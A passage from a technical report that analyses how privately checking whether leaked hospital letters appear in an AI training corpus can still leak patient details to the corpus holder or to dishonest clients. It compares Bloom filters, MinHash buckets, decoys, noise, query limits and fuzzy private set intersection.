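A corpus holder could also publish a compact summary of its corpus and let people search it on their own computers. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) describes such a summary of the Pile, a public text collection, built with a Bloom filter. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, the software applies several hash functions to it and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To check a string, the software applies the same functions and reads the bits at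 the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the string was never added. If all are 1, it probably was, although other strings may have set those bits.

The researchers divided each document into blocks of 50 characters and added every block to the filter. Someone checking a text looks up every 50-character sequence in it, because they don't know where the blocks begin. Any passage of at least 99 characters that also appears in the corpus must contain a complete block. The filter for the Pile is 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the text, and gives a false match for about one string in 1,000. The researchers also made a 26-gigabyte filter of the training data for StarCoder, a model that writes code. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that the public can use this filter to check whether the model's output overlaps with that data.

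Marone and Van Durme's tool should still detect the unchanged parts of an edited letter, although they describe it as unable to do fuzzy matching. A 1,200-character letter contains at least 23 complete blocks, and changing the date affects at most two of them. If someone replaced 10% of the words at random, about 9 of the 23 blocks would probably still match, whereas the hospital should expect about one false match by chance. Marone and Van Durme's own test would reject such a copy because it requires one continuous match covering more than 90% of the text. A hospital would need a looser rule, but other patients' letters from the same template would also match many blocks.

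*LSHBloom* (2024) detects near-copies with one Bloom filter for each MinHash band. At the 14 bits per entry that Marone and Van Durme used, the 200 billion band keys in the earlier example would need 350 gigabytes instead of 3.2 terabytes. But a Bloom filter doesn't record which window a key came from, so the hospital could not tell whether three matches came from one window or three. If the corpus had 10,000 windows with a similarity of 0.5 to the letter, each of the letter's bands would match about 300 of them on average. Nearly every band would then match, even if the corpus contained no copy of the letter.

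A hospital that searches a published filter reveals nothing to the corpus holder because it never sends a query. But anyone else can search the filter too, as often as they like. Marone and Van Durme acknowledge that hashing gives little protection when the possible strings are easy to list. Fifty characters can hold a name, a discharge date and the start of a diagnosis, so a published filter could help a stranger find out about a patient.

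## What a query reveals to the corpus holder

To check one letter, the hospital sends 20 bucket identifiers of 20 bits each. A single identifier reveals little, because about 9,500 of the 10 billion windows share it. But the corpus holder knows that all 20 belong to the same letter, so it can look for windows that appear in several of the buckets. On average, only about 0.009 unrelated windows (10^10/2^40) match a given pair of identifiers.

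### Combining the buckets

The corpus holder does not know which bands a copy would share with the letter, so it counts how many of the 20 buckets contain each window. There are 190 possible pairs of buckets and 1,140 possible sets of three, which gives these averages:

| Buckets that contain the window | Unrelated windows expected | Chance for a copy with similarity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 191,000 | 99.96% |
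| At least 2 | 1.7 | 99.6% |
| At least 3 | 0.00001 | 98.0% |

The hospital treats a window as a candidate if three bands agree. The corpus holder can apply the same rule to the buckets and get almost the same list of candidates, even though the OPRF hides the hospital's result. The corpus holder can also read the windows, which the hospital cannot.

Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites, has a similar weakness. For each page, the browser takes 32-bit hash prefixes of the address and of shorter forms of it, such as the folder and the whole site, and checks them against a list of dangerous addresses. Kumar (2015), in *Google Safe Browsing*, considered one matching prefix harmless but thought two matches were a privacy problem. Trail of Bits' *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* (2019) concluded that sending many related prefixes at once undoes much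 of the protection. *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing* challenged Google's claim that it could not recover the addresses people visited.

### Letters the corpus holder has never seen

If the letter is in the corpus, the corpus holder can infer from the query that the text is probably a genuine medical record, but a removal request would reveal that anyway.

A query does more harm if the letter is not in the corpus, because the query can then expose someone whose record the corpus holder never had. If 4 of the hospital's 5,000 letters have copies in the corpus, the other 4,996 letters are in this position.

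The corpus holder cannot read such a letter, but it can test guesses about the contents. In the earlier example, it knows everything except the discharge date and the diagnosis, which leaves 365,000 candidate letters. It can compute the 20 identifiers for each candidate and compare them with the query.

Suppose that the diagnosis is a single word that appears once, so it affects 3 of the letter's 198 shingles. Each of the 100 MinHash values has a 3/198 chance of coming from one of those shingles. The chance that at least one value does is:

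1 - (195/198)^100 ≈ 78%.

In that case, only candidates with the correct diagnosis will reproduce all 20 identifiers, so the corpus holder learns the diagnosis. In the other 22% of cases, about 220 of the 1,000 possible diagnoses would still fit. If the letter mentions the diagnosis three times, the chance of exposing it rises to 99%. Replacing dates with a placeholder before hashing would keep the discharge date out of the query but leave the diagnosis in.

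The corpus holder can guess the letter one part at a time. Another patient's letter that differs only in the name has a similarity of 0.89, so it would share about 11 of the 20 identifiers. If the corpus contains such a letter, the corpus holder can start from it, try different names and keep the changes that produce more matches. Nobody appears to have tested this on medical letters, but the principle is well established. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) describes an attack on hashes that reveal only whether two inputs are within a certain distance. An attacker whose guess is exactly at that distance can flip one bit at a time and see whether the answer changes, which takes at most n tests for an n-bit input.

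### Why the hashes themselves leak

A similarity hash has to preserve some information about the text to be useful for finding similar texts. *Locality Sensitive Hashing with Extended Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, Kawamoto and Murakami, 2020) gives the example of a person who has rated film A, film B or both. A randomly chosen function converts the person's ratings into one bit. The bit reveals nothing if the function stays secret, but people need to use the same function to compare their hashes. Half of the time, the function gives one of the three possibilities a different bit from the other two. If that possibility is the person's, anyone who knows the function can tell from the bit exactly which films the person rated.

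Fernandes and colleagues compare this with k-anonymity, which can fail when someone combines several groups, as the corpus holder does with the 20 buckets.

Turati and colleagues tested attacks on two systems that relied on similarity hashes for privacy. The first was Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), Google's proposal for showing people relevant ads without revealing their browsing history. The browser computed a SimHash of the websites someone had visited in a week, and a server grouped people with similar hashes into cohorts. Advertisers saw only the cohort's identifier. In a 2021 trial, Google divided users into about 33,000 cohorts of at least 2,000 people each.

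The researchers first looked for browsing histories that would produce a given SimHash. Each bit of the hash shows whether the random numbers for the visited websites add up to more or less than zero, which gives the attacker one inequality. The researchers then used integer programming, a standard optimisation method, to search a list of 32 items for the largest subset that satisfies all the inequalities.

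The search found a match in 95% of attempts for 10-bit hashes, 64% for 15 bits and 34% for 20 bits. The 20-bit searches took about six seconds on average. A match is only one possible history, because many histories share the same short hash. A longer hash makes a match harder to find, but isn't necessarily safer, because each extra bit rules out about half of an attacker's remaining guesses.

Turati and colleagues then tried to recover real histories, using film ratings because they had no browsing data. They trained a neural network on 120,000 people's film histories to generate plausible new ones, then used integer programming to pick a subset of each that matched the target's 15-bit hash. According to the abstract, the attack reconstructed at least 10% of the history for at least 30% of users. In the detailed results, the figure is about 28% of cases, from tests on only five target histories.

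Much of that success probably came from the popularity of certain films. The neural network did not use the target's hash, but its histories shared an average of 2.4 films with the target, and about half of them contained at least 10% of the target's films. Selecting a subset that matched the hash reduced the average overlap to 1.8 films, although the share of correct films rose from 9% to 12%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a 15-bit hash reveals by itself.

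Google dropped FLoC and proposed a system called Topics, which Turati and colleagues thought looked more promising. Beugin and McDaniel (2023) were more critical of such systems in *Interest-disclosing Mechanisms for Advertising are Privacy-Exposing (not Preserving)*.

The attack on MinHash is more relevant to the audit. The MinHash Hierarchy is a proposed system for studying traffic, in which roadside checkpoints record the MinHash values of the identifiers of passing vehicles. Each checkpoint keeps the smallest value it has seen for each hash function. An attacker who knows a vehicle's identifier can compute its values and compare them:

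- If any of the vehicle's values is smaller than the checkpoint's, the vehicle did not pass, because the checkpoint would have recorded the smaller value.
- Otherwise, if any of the values are equal, the vehicle almost certainly passed.
- If all of the vehicle's values are larger, it may have passed.

Turati and colleagues simulated this attack with 30,000 taxi routes in Porto, 7,744 checkpoints and 200 hash functions. The average taxi passed 26 checkpoints, and the attack narrowed the possible checkpoints to about 806, or 10% of the total. They also disproved the designers' claim that the system had a formal privacy guarantee.

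The same reasoning applies to text if the corpus holder can see the MinHash values. It could hash every three-word sequence in its corpus and look for the letter's 100 values among the results. Those values would come from about 79 different sequences on average, so the corpus holder could recover up to 40% of the letter's three-word sequences. Many of them would overlap, which would help it piece sentences together.

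The lookup sends bucket identifiers instead of the values themselves. Each identifier is a shortened hash of five values, so the corpus holder cannot test one shingle at a time and has to guess enough of the text to get all five values right. This makes it harder to reconstruct an unknown letter, but the corpus holder can still run the test of 365,000 candidates. No experiment has measured how much of a letter someone could recover from its bucket identifiers.

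The closest measurements of how much a few bits can reveal come from images. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) reports attempts to reconstruct six handwritten digits from leaked bits. Most of the reconstructions were wrong when 8 bits leaked, but all six were right at 30 bits. A letter's text can vary in far more ways than an image of a digit, but the hospital's query also contains far more bits, 400 in total.

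### Linking queries to each other and to the hospital

The hospital's network address and login identify it, and 20 requests that arrive together are easy to recognise as coming from one letter. Hiding the address may not be enough if the timing of the requests identifies the sender. Kumar noted that visits to related pages close together make Safe Browsing's problem worse. Li and colleagues describe how a password service's operator could email someone hidden tracking content, learn their network address when they open the email, and match that address to their queries.

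The corpus holder can also compare queries with each other. Two patients' letters with a similarity of 0.89 share about 11 identifiers, so the holder could sort the hospital's letters by template without reading any of them. If it recognised a cancer clinic's template, it could count the letters from that clinic. *Spruce* (2026) describes a search system with a related leak. The system hides the documents and queries from its servers, but repeated searches can still reveal roughly which documents are similar, because the same storage positions come up together.

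Repeating an audit adds to the exposure. If the hospital checks the same letter against each new corpus, the corpus holder will be able to recognize it from the same 20 identifiers. Changing the hash functions would hide this from a simple comparison, but it would also give the corpus holder another 100 MinHash values. In the earlier example, linking a second query to the first would raise the chance of exposing the diagnosis from 78% to 95%.

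FLoC had a similar problem over time. Turati and colleagues cite a study by Berke and Calacci, who could identify 95% of users' devices after four weeks by following each device's sequence of cohorts.

Even when a query's contents are perfectly hidden, the corpus holder learns that someone asked. A sudden request to check 5,000 letters suggests a breach of about that size, perhaps before the hospital has announced it. To hide this, the hospital could send the same number of queries every month, using dummy letters to make up the number. This would use 15 gigabytes a month for 5,000 letters. A patient who asks directly reveals that they fear a leak, unless someone else sends the request for them.

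### Separating and mixing the requests

The hospital could send its 20 requests separately, at random times, through a relay that removes its identity. Google already uses such a relay for Safe Browsing. Its *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* explains that Chrome encrypts the hash prefixes and sends them to a privacy server, which forwards them without user identifiers. The relay protects the hospital's identity only if the relay and the corpus holder do not work together. Without identities, the corpus holder loses a simple way to limit how many queries each hospital sends.

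Separate requests make it harder to assemble a letter's 20 identifiers, but the corpus holder can still test a guessed letter against all the requests it has received. A batch of 5,000 letters would cover only about 0.5% of the buckets in each table. An unrelated text would therefore match 0.1 of its 20 identifiers on average, while a correctly guessed letter would match all 20.

A trusted registry could create a bigger batch by combining requests from many hospitals. With 500,000 letters, the batch would cover 38% of the buckets in each table, and an unrelated text would match about 7.6 of its 20 identifiers on average. But the chance that it would match all 20 is only about 1 in 270 million, so the corpus holder could still confirm a correct guess at a whole letter.

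Mixing requests from different hospitals does more to hide small details. If the corpus holder knew everything but the diagnosis, about 160 of the 999 wrong diagnoses would still fit the requests on average, compared with 48 if it could link the 20 requests. This protection depends on many hospitals taking part at the same time. Mixing does not change the download for each letter. If the registry prepares the queries itself, it also has to hold half a million medical letters. If it only forwards the requests, it would see the identifiers and could test guesses too.

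### Decoy queries

Adding requests for random buckets would do little to protect the letter. The corpus holder would test its guesses against all the requests, and the random identifiers would almost never match a plausible letter.

Decoys work better if they look like real letters. For each letter, the hospital could send nine decoys with the same patient details but different diagnoses. The corpus holder might then find ten diagnoses that fit and be unable to tell for sure which is real, although it could favour the most common. This would hide the diagnosis but not the patient's name. Using the names of patients whose letters never leaked would help hide who was affected but would also reveal information about those patients. Nine decoys per letter would increase the download for 5,000 letters from 15 to 153 gigabytes.

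*Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024) describes a search system from Apple that uses decoys with a mathematical guarantee. The paper notes that earlier decoy schemes lost their protection when their assumptions about what an attacker knew were wrong. The system divides its database into clusters of similar items. Each person's device sends its real requests and a random number of fake ones through an anonymising network, at random times within a fixed period.

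The guarantee, called differential privacy, limits how much the server's observations can depend on any one person's queries. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. Any given observation can be at most e^ε times as likely with one set of queries from that person as with another, apart from a very small probability of failure. Wally uses ε = 0.1, which allows the two likelihoods to differ by about 11%.

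When 500,000 people each send one real request and there are 256 clusters, Wally needs fewer than two fake requests per person on average. On a database of 3.2 million documents, it transferred 0.56 megabytes per query, including the fake requests. It keeps both numbers low by using a few large clusters and comparing encrypted queries on the server.

The near-copy lookup has many more buckets. Asi and colleagues put the average number of fake requests per person, with 500,000 people taking part, at no more than:

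0.006 × real requests per person × number of buckets.

The proof's parameters imply about twice that. If each letter counts as one person, the lookup has 20 real requests and about 21 million (20 × 2^20) buckets. Even the lower figure then means 2.5 million fake requests and 384 gigabytes of downloads per letter. With only 5,000 letters in the batch, each would need 100 times as many fake requests, or about 250 million. The hospital would do better to download the whole 3.2-terabyte index once.

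The guarantee also weakens if the hospital repeats a query. Under the simplest calculation, checking the same letter every month for a year raises ε from 0.1 to 1.2, which allows a 3.3-fold difference. Asi and colleagues say a more careful analysis would give a better figure for people who take part many times.

### Adding noise to the bucket identifier

The hospital could also make the identifier less precise. *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* (Hua, Namavari and colleagues, 2021) tests this in a system that lets people check whether an image resembles known misinformation. That system is the closest tested equivalent of the near-copy lookup because it uses a similarity hash to choose the bucket.

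The user's device computes a 256-bit perceptual hash of the image and chooses 9 of its bits at random. It flips each chosen bit with 5% probability and sends the result. The server returns every image whose hash differs from the request in at most 3 of those 9 positions.

The researchers simulated 1.2 million requests based on images shared on Twitter. They assumed the server would try to recognise requests for the most popular image, which made up 0.2% of the total. They aimed to make most of the server's positive guesses wrong. Without noise, 9 bits were already too many because 53% of those guesses were right, whereas with noise fewer than half were right. However, finding at least 95% of similar images required an average bucket containing 9.3% of the database.

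If the audit needed buckets of the same proportion, each would contain 930 million windows. At 16 bytes per window, the hospital would download about 15 gigabytes for every letter, or 74 terabytes for all 5,000. The right proportion for letters could be quite different. In a second test, with images from 4chan, the most popular image made up only 0.02% of requests, and a bucket with 2.1% of the database was enough. A common diagnosis such as pneumonia could easily account for more than 0.2% of a hospital's letters, so the audit might need larger buckets than the Twitter test.

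Repeated queries also defeat the noise. If the server can link several requests to the same image, it can average out the flipped bits and identify the image almost perfectly. Using the same noise each time prevents this but makes the requests easier to link. Hua and colleagues were unsure which risk was greater. They suggest that the device could store recent results to avoid repeating queries, which would work for the hospital only until the corpus changed.

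Fernandes and colleagues also flip bits of a similarity hash, but they prove a form of differential privacy that makes similar inputs harder to tell apart than very different ones. In one of their examples, each bit of a 20-bit hash is flipped with a probability of about 27%. This gives an ε of 5 for fairly similar inputs, which still allows one input to be about 148 times as likely as the other to produce a given output.

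That much noise would make the near-copy lookup almost useless. A 20-bit identifier would stay unchanged only 0.2% of the time, so the hospital would nearly always download the wrong bucket. The corpus holder could return every bucket whose identifier differed from the noisy one in up to five bits, but the hospital would then have to download 21,700 buckets, or 3.3 gigabytes, for each band, and the correct bucket would still be missing 46% of the time.

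Adding noise to the database can protect its documents, but it does not hide what someone searches for. *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (2026), for example, groups documents into buckets with SimHash and adds noise to each bucket's count before releasing it.

### Choosing buckets by a harmless attribute

The hospital could download a whole section of the index instead of sending identifiers based on the letter's text. It should choose the section by something the corpus holder already knows or has little use for, such as the letter's language, just as a password's bucket can be chosen by username.

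The size of the download depends on how common the attribute is. If half the corpus is in English, an English hospital would have to download half the index, or 1.6 terabytes. If 0.5% is in Danish, a Danish hospital would need only 16 gigabytes, and it could use the same download to check all its letters.

An English hospital may do better to download a section of the index chosen by type of text. If the corpus holder can pick out the 1% of windows that look like medical text, that section is 32 gigabytes. This is about twice the download for checking 5,000 letters with 20-bit prefixes, but the download reveals only that the hospital is looking for medical text. The corpus holder still has to process the blinded band keys, so it also learns roughly how many letters the hospital is checking. It can no longer test guesses about what the letters say.

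Dividing the corpus by source is riskier. If the hospital asked only for windows from the forum where the intruders posted the letters, it would miss the copies on other sites and tell the corpus holder where to look. Dividing it by language or text type can also miss copies, because software has to label billions of windows and might not recognise a discharge letter surrounded by forum posts as medical.

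## What the answers reveal to the person asking

The OPRF stops a client from reading the index, but the client can still learn about the corpus from the answers to its queries. In an extraction attack, the attacker reconstructs database entries by sending many permitted queries. The attacker can follow the protocol exactly, so each query looks like one a hospital might send.

### Why a "similar" answer narrows the search

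Suppose a record contains a patient's name and a three-digit file number, and someone knows everything except the number. If a service reports only exact matches, each wrong guess rules out one number. Finding the number takes about 500 guesses on average and 1,000 at most.

If the service also answers "similar" when a guess has one wrong digit, each guess tests 28 numbers, the guess itself and the 27 that differ from it in one digit. Fifty guesses are then enough to get at least two digits of any number right, because three digits always include either two low ones (0–4) or two high ones (5–9). Twenty-five guesses can cover every combination of two low digits in any two positions, and another 25 can do the same for high digits. After a "similar" answer, only 27 numbers remain, and finding the right one takes at most 10 more guesses, for a total of no more than 60.

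The first "similar" answer also confirms that the patient has a record in the database, which may be all the client wanted to know.

Other graded answers, such as the scores from password strength meters, can leak information in the same way. Many websites use these meters, and some are trained on real passwords. *On the Account Security Risks Posed by Password Strength Meters* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11 meters and found five vulnerable to membership inference.

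### How much a password service gives away

Pal and colleagues measured the effect for MIGP, their service that recognises variants of leaked passwords. They sampled 25,000 username and password pairs from the service's data. The simulated attacker received each username and tried to find the password. It also had a separate set of other people's leaked passwords, so it could not start from another of the target's passwords.

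The attacker tried the most common passwords in order against an exact-match service, but against MIGP it looked for guesses that would get a positive answer for the most people, then used each answer to narrow its list. Finding the best series of guesses is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case, so the researchers used an approximate method. They also limited the attacker's list to a million common passwords, which covered about 24% of users.

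The table shows how many passwords the attacker found with 1,000 queries per target.

| Service | No passwords blocked | 10,000 most common passwords blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 6.57% | 0.27% |
| 10 variants on the server | 13.58% | 3.34% |
| 100 variants on the server | 17.18% | 4.87% |
| 10 variants on each side | – | 8.49% |
| 100 variants from the client | – | 10.60% |

Storing 100 variants raised the success rate 2.6-fold, from 6.57% to 17.18%, although the paper's text gives the increase as 2.8-fold. The attacker found roughly 70% of the passwords it could have found with its list.

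An attacker with few queries gained much less. With 10 queries, the attacker succeeded 1.64% of the time against exact matching, 2.14% against 10 variants and 1.69% against 100. Up to about 230 queries, 100 variants were safer than 10, because a "similar" answer left the attacker with more candidates to rule out.

Putting the most common passwords on a blocklist and leaving them out of the data makes extraction harder (right-hand column) and saves storage. The service answers "none" for any password on the blocklist, and the client's software can warn about it without asking the server. With the blocklist, the attack was 18 times as successful against the 100-variant service as against an exact-match service (4.87% against 0.27%), though less successful than against an exact-match service without a blocklist (6.57%).

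The server cannot check whether the client's variants are real, so an attacker can send 100 unrelated guesses with each query instead and test about 100,000 passwords with 1,000 queries. This raised the attacker's success rate from 4.87% to 10.60%. In theory, the client could show that its variants were real with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Pal and colleagues left open whether such a proof could be practical. For sensitive data, they recommended allowing only server-side variants and strictly limiting queries.

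### The leak in Cloudflare's deployment

Pal and colleagues' experiment assumed that the attacker learned only whether each guess was a match, similar or neither. In *Breach Extraction Attacks*, Pasquini, Francati and colleagues (2023) formally defined what the MIGP protocol itself leaks and found that Cloudflare's implementation leaked additional information. Their attacker is a client that follows the protocol and tries to learn about the stored passwords from what it receives.

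*Asymmetric PSI and Its Leakage* (Kornaropoulos, 2024), a talk about the same work, described using deep neural networks to exploit the leak and reconstruct stored credentials. The attack was a finalist for a 2024 Pwnie Award, a prize from the hacking community, according to George Mason University's *Computer Science paper nominated for Pwnie Award in Best Cryptographic Attack category* (2024). The researchers also designed MIGP 2.0, a version of the protocol intended to minimise the leakage and prevent their attacks.

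The percentages in the table are therefore better read as a minimum for the deployed service. Cloudflare had no blocklist, but it limited the damage by using only breach data already widely available on underground forums.

Kornaropoulos traced the problem to a compromise designers make when one party's set is far larger than the other's. Fully private protocols become too slow in that case, so designers accept some leakage. The same compromise applies to the near-copy lookup, where the hospital would have 100,000 band keys to compare with the corpus holder's 200 billion.

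### Guessing the letters in a corpus

A corpus holder cannot rely on Cloudflare's defence, because parts of a training corpus may not be public. Much of the corpus comes from public web pages, but some of those pages may no longer be online, and the rest of the corpus may come from private or licensed sources. An extraction attack could expose people who have nothing to do with the hospital.

The near-copy lookup also gives a more detailed answer than MIGP. The client counts the agreeing bands on its own computer, so while an honest hospital checks only whether at least three agree, a dishonest client can use the full count, from 0 to 20.

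Suppose that the corpus contains a 200-word version of Anna Bell's letter, with her name in three places and her diagnosis in one. Both sides have replaced the dates with a placeholder. Someone who has the hospital's blank template fills in guesses and sends them as queries:

| Guess | Similarity to the real letter | Agreeing bands, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, wrong diagnosis | 0.86 | 9 |
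| Wrong name, right diagnosis | 0.89 | 11 |
| Right name, wrong diagnosis | 0.97 | 17 |
| Right name, right diagnosis | 1.00 | 20 |

All four guesses would almost always pass the three-band test, so a plain yes or no would reveal only that the corpus contains a letter of this type. The count also shows which details are right. With 1,000 possible names and 1,000 possible diagnoses, an exact lookup could take a million guesses. Someone who sees the count can find the name first and then the diagnosis, in about 2,000 guesses at most. This won't always work, because there is a 22% chance that none of the real letter's MinHash values depend on the diagnosis.

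Hiding the count would not fully solve the problem. The client could alter the rest of the letter until a guess only just failed the test, so that one more correct detail would change the answer to yes. Kornaropoulos and Efstathopoulos examined this type of weakness in *The Case of Adversarial Inputs for Secure Similarity Approximation Protocols*. In the protocols they considered, each side computes its own similarity hashes using random choices that both sides know, so a dishonest party can design an input to suit its purpose.

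The client can test guesses without hashing a complete letter, because a normal query contains 20 blinded band keys and each could come from a different guess. If the client knew everything in the letter except the diagnosis, it could work out in advance which bands each possible diagnosis would change. About 780 of the 1,000 diagnoses would change at least one band, and the client could test each of these with a single band key, using 39 normal-sized queries in total.

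### What the window numbers add

A dishonest client can use the window numbers behind the three-band test to connect facts about one person. Without them, it might discover that the names Bell and Reed and the diagnoses pneumonia and asthma all appear in letters from the hospital, but not who had which illness. The window numbers let it see that "Bell" and "pneumonia" both raise the count for the same window.

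A client can also use the window numbers to link separate queries. If the corpus holder numbers its windows in order, two texts that match neighbouring windows probably come from the same page, so a client could connect a letter with the forum posts around it. Random numbering would prevent this, but the bands of each window would still need to share a number for the three-band test to work.

The developer also has secrets to protect. A competitor could take 1,000 pages from each of 100 websites and use the lookup to estimate how much of each site the developer had copied. The downloads would total about 305 gigabytes, which a company could manage. European law does not require developers to disclose the specific works they used, so some would probably refuse to run a lookup that revealed them. Copyright owners might want access to the lookup to find out whether their works were used.

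Updates create another leak. Pal and colleagues warn that if the server kept the same key, a client could identify new entries by comparing old and new copies of a bucket. Deletions cause a similar problem. Someone who saved the relevant buckets before the corpus holder deleted Anna Bell's letter could keep testing guesses against the saved copy, because the corpus holder would still compute keyed hashes with the old key.

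Changing the key would stop this. Pal and colleagues suggest the server store the full result of the calculation for each entry, so that it can convert the result to a new key without repeating any slow hashing. This would require 6.4 terabytes of extra storage for 200 billion band keys at 32 bytes each. Each key change would also take about as much processor time as building the index.

### Limiting the number of queries

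A query limit that allows the hospital to check 5,000 letters also allows a dishonest client to test the diagnoses of about 128 people, at 39 queries each. The corpus holder cannot limit queries per patient because it does not know which patient a query is about.

A server cannot rely on limiting requests for each bucket, because a client can ask for one person's bucket while sending a blinded value for someone else, as Pal and colleagues point out. They recommend limiting queries by network address, by browser cookie or with tokens from a system such as Privacy Pass. Privacy Pass lets a server recognise a valid token without knowing who received it, so a hospital could send its queries through an anonymous relay and the server could still limit them.

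The limit has to apply to the number of values as well as the number of queries. In the near-copy lookup, the corpus holder can count the blinded values. Counting may be harder in some faster PSI protocols, which pack a client's items into a single data structure. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, describes a workshop talk on the security problems that arise when a dishonest client packs in more items than expected.

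Slow hashing hardly helps, because at 95 milliseconds per band key it would add only 74 seconds of processor time for the 39 queries about one patient, compared with about 2.6 hours for the hospital's 5,000 letters.

A strict limit on queries would mainly shut out organisations with many records. At 10 queries a day, the hospital would need 500 days to check all of its letters, but a patient could check their own letter immediately and a curious relative could test a diagnosis in four days.

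### Requiring proof that the asker owns the record

The corpus holder could instead accept queries only about genuine letters that the asker is entitled to check. Ordinary secure computation protocols do not enforce this because, as *Laconic PSI on Authenticated Inputs and Applications* (2025) notes, they do not restrict what a dishonest party enters. The paper proposes a form of PSI that works on authenticated inputs.

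For the audit, a health authority might sign each genuine letter. The client would then have to prove that its blinded band keys came from a signed letter, without revealing the letter. The proof would have to cover the text cleaning, the shingles and the MinHash calculation. This is more complicated than proving that one password is a variant of another, which Pal and colleagues considered an open problem. The authority could avoid the proof by computing the band keys itself, but it would then need to read the letters.

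If hospitals signed their own letters, the system would be easier to run, but a dishonest employee could invent a letter about a neighbour and sign it. Any signature requirement would also exclude patients who have only a screenshot of the leaked copy and former patients of hospitals that have closed. Breach-notification services often have the leaked text but would have no signature for it.

It may be easier to control who receives the answer. Cloudflare's firewall sends its results to the website, and Pal and colleagues warn that the website should not show them to anyone who isn't logged in. Similarly, a trusted service could accept a query from anyone but send the result only to the contact address in the patient's hospital record. A stranger who submitted guesses would learn nothing. But a patient might receive an alarming message about a query they never made, and someone whose address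 had changed might receive nothing.

### Giving only totals

An auditor may need to know only how many of a hospital's letters are in the corpus. The version of PSI by Adir and colleagues that returns only the number of matches would be enough for this. In the basic near-copy lookup, the client does the comparison itself, so the corpus holder cannot replace the detailed answer with a total.

Totals can still reveal individual answers. *Learning from Functionality Outputs* (Falzon, 2025) gives the example of a party who wants to know whether a particular item is in another party's set, using a protocol that reveals only how many items their two sets share. In the audit, a client could submit a batch of letters twice, once with Anna Bell's letter and once without it. If the total is one lower without her letter, it has a match. Requiring at least 100 letters in each batch would not prevent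 this, because the client could fill the other 99 places with nonsense.

A client could also find every match by repeatedly dividing a batch in half. If 4 of 5,000 letters match, this takes at most 52 queries after the first total.

Adding random noise makes such comparisons less reliable. *On the Privacy of Sublinear-Communication Jaccard Index Estimation via Min-hash* describes a two-party protocol that achieves differential privacy by adding noise to the number of matching MinHash values. The paper also challenges what it calls a folklore belief that MinHash alone protects the inputs.

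The corpus holder could apply the same kind of noise to the total number of matching letters. If the noise changes each total by 2 on average (ε = 0.5), a true total of 4 might appear as 2 or 6, and changing the answer for one letter could make any reported total at most 1.65 times as likely. But the client could average the noise out by asking repeatedly. After 10 queries with fresh noise, that limit would rise from 1.65 to about 148.

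Noisy totals would work well for a regulator that wanted to know whether a corpus contained hundreds of medical letters. But patients could not use them to find out whether their own letters were in the corpus, and the hospital would not know whom to warn.

### Blocking common text

The corpus holder could delete any band key that appears in more than, say, 100 windows. This would remove much of the template text but do little to prevent guesses about a patient. A password blocklist works because attackers try common passwords first, but a band that depends on Anna Bell's name or diagnosis would probably be rare, so it would stay in the index.

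Pal and colleagues reported a similar limit among users who did not have common passwords. Even with 10,000 passwords blocked, an attacker with 1,000 queries found 2.98% of these users' passwords when the server stored 10 variants, compared with 0.27% when it used exact matching.

Blocking common text could also hide the worst leaks. If more than 100 websites had reposted Anna Bell's letter, the corpus holder might remove all the letter's band keys. The lookup would then find nothing, even though a model would be especially likely to have memorised a letter repeated that often. The corpus holder could mark the entries as blocked instead of deleting them, but then anyone who guessed the letter could learn from the mark that it was in the corpus many times.

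### Requiring identifying details

A corpus holder could combine each band key with the patient's date of birth before computing the keyed hash, just as MIGP combines each password with a username. There are about 29,000 dates in 80 years, so someone who did not know the date might need 29,000 times as many guesses. The corpus holder would not have to see the date or trust the client to supply the right one.

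Requiring a date of birth would protect patients from strangers, but relatives, former partners and employers often know it. Also requiring a hospital number would stop many of them, but it would also stop patients who had lost the number. The hospital would have both details, but it would miss any reposted record that left one out.

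## Lookups that hide the bucket as well

The bucket identifiers are the weak point of the near-copy lookup, because the corpus holder can use them to test guesses about a letter. Several techniques let a client search a database without sending any identifier. They need more traffic, more computation or trust in special hardware, and some work only on data unlike a training corpus.

### Fuzzy private set intersection

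In fuzzy private set intersection, each party represents its items as points, which are lists of d numbers called coordinates. The receiver learns which of the sender's points lie within distance δ of one of its own, and the sender learns nothing about the receiver's points except how many there are. In the audit, the hospital would be the receiver.

Most recent protocols support three distance measures. For example, the coordinates of the points (20, 50) and (21, 47) differ by 1 and 3. Their L∞ distance is the larger difference, 3. Their L1 distance is the sum, 4, and their L2 distance is the length of a straight line between them, about 3.2.

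Comparing 5,000 letters with 10 billion windows would take 50 trillion secure comparisons. To avoid this, the protocols first give nearby points a shared identifier, and then compare only the points whose identifiers agree. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF*, do it as follows, here with δ = 2:

1. The sender has the point (20, 50). It assigns one random number, say 731, to the values 18 to 22 in the first coordinate, and another, say 264, to the values 48 to 52 in the second. The point's total is 995.
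2. The receiver looks up its own coordinates in the sender's list through a variant of the OPRF. Each party gets a random-looking share of the result, and only the two shares together reveal it.
3. The parties add up their shares. The receiver's point (21, 49) also has a total of 995. The point (21, 60) has a random total, because 60 is outside the sender's interval.
4. They repeat the process with the roles reversed, combine the two totals and apply a keyed hash. The result is the point's identifier.
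5. They check the exact distance between points with the same identifier, again using shares.

A large δ makes the intervals long. With δ = 1,024, each interval contains 2,049 values, but binary numbers that begin with the same digits form a block, and 12 blocks are enough to cover the interval. For 4,096 points per side with eight coordinates each, using blocks reduced the traffic from 4.2 gigabytes to 366 megabytes and halved the running time to 10 seconds.

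The table gives results for L∞ distance with δ = 16, from Yang and colleagues and from Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching*.

| Protocol | Points per side | Coordinates | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 65,536 | 4 | 17 s | 0.9 GB |
| Yang and colleagues | 65,536 | 16 | 42 s | 3.4 GB |
| Hao and colleagues, few coordinates | 262,144 | 2 | 20 s | 0.1 GB |
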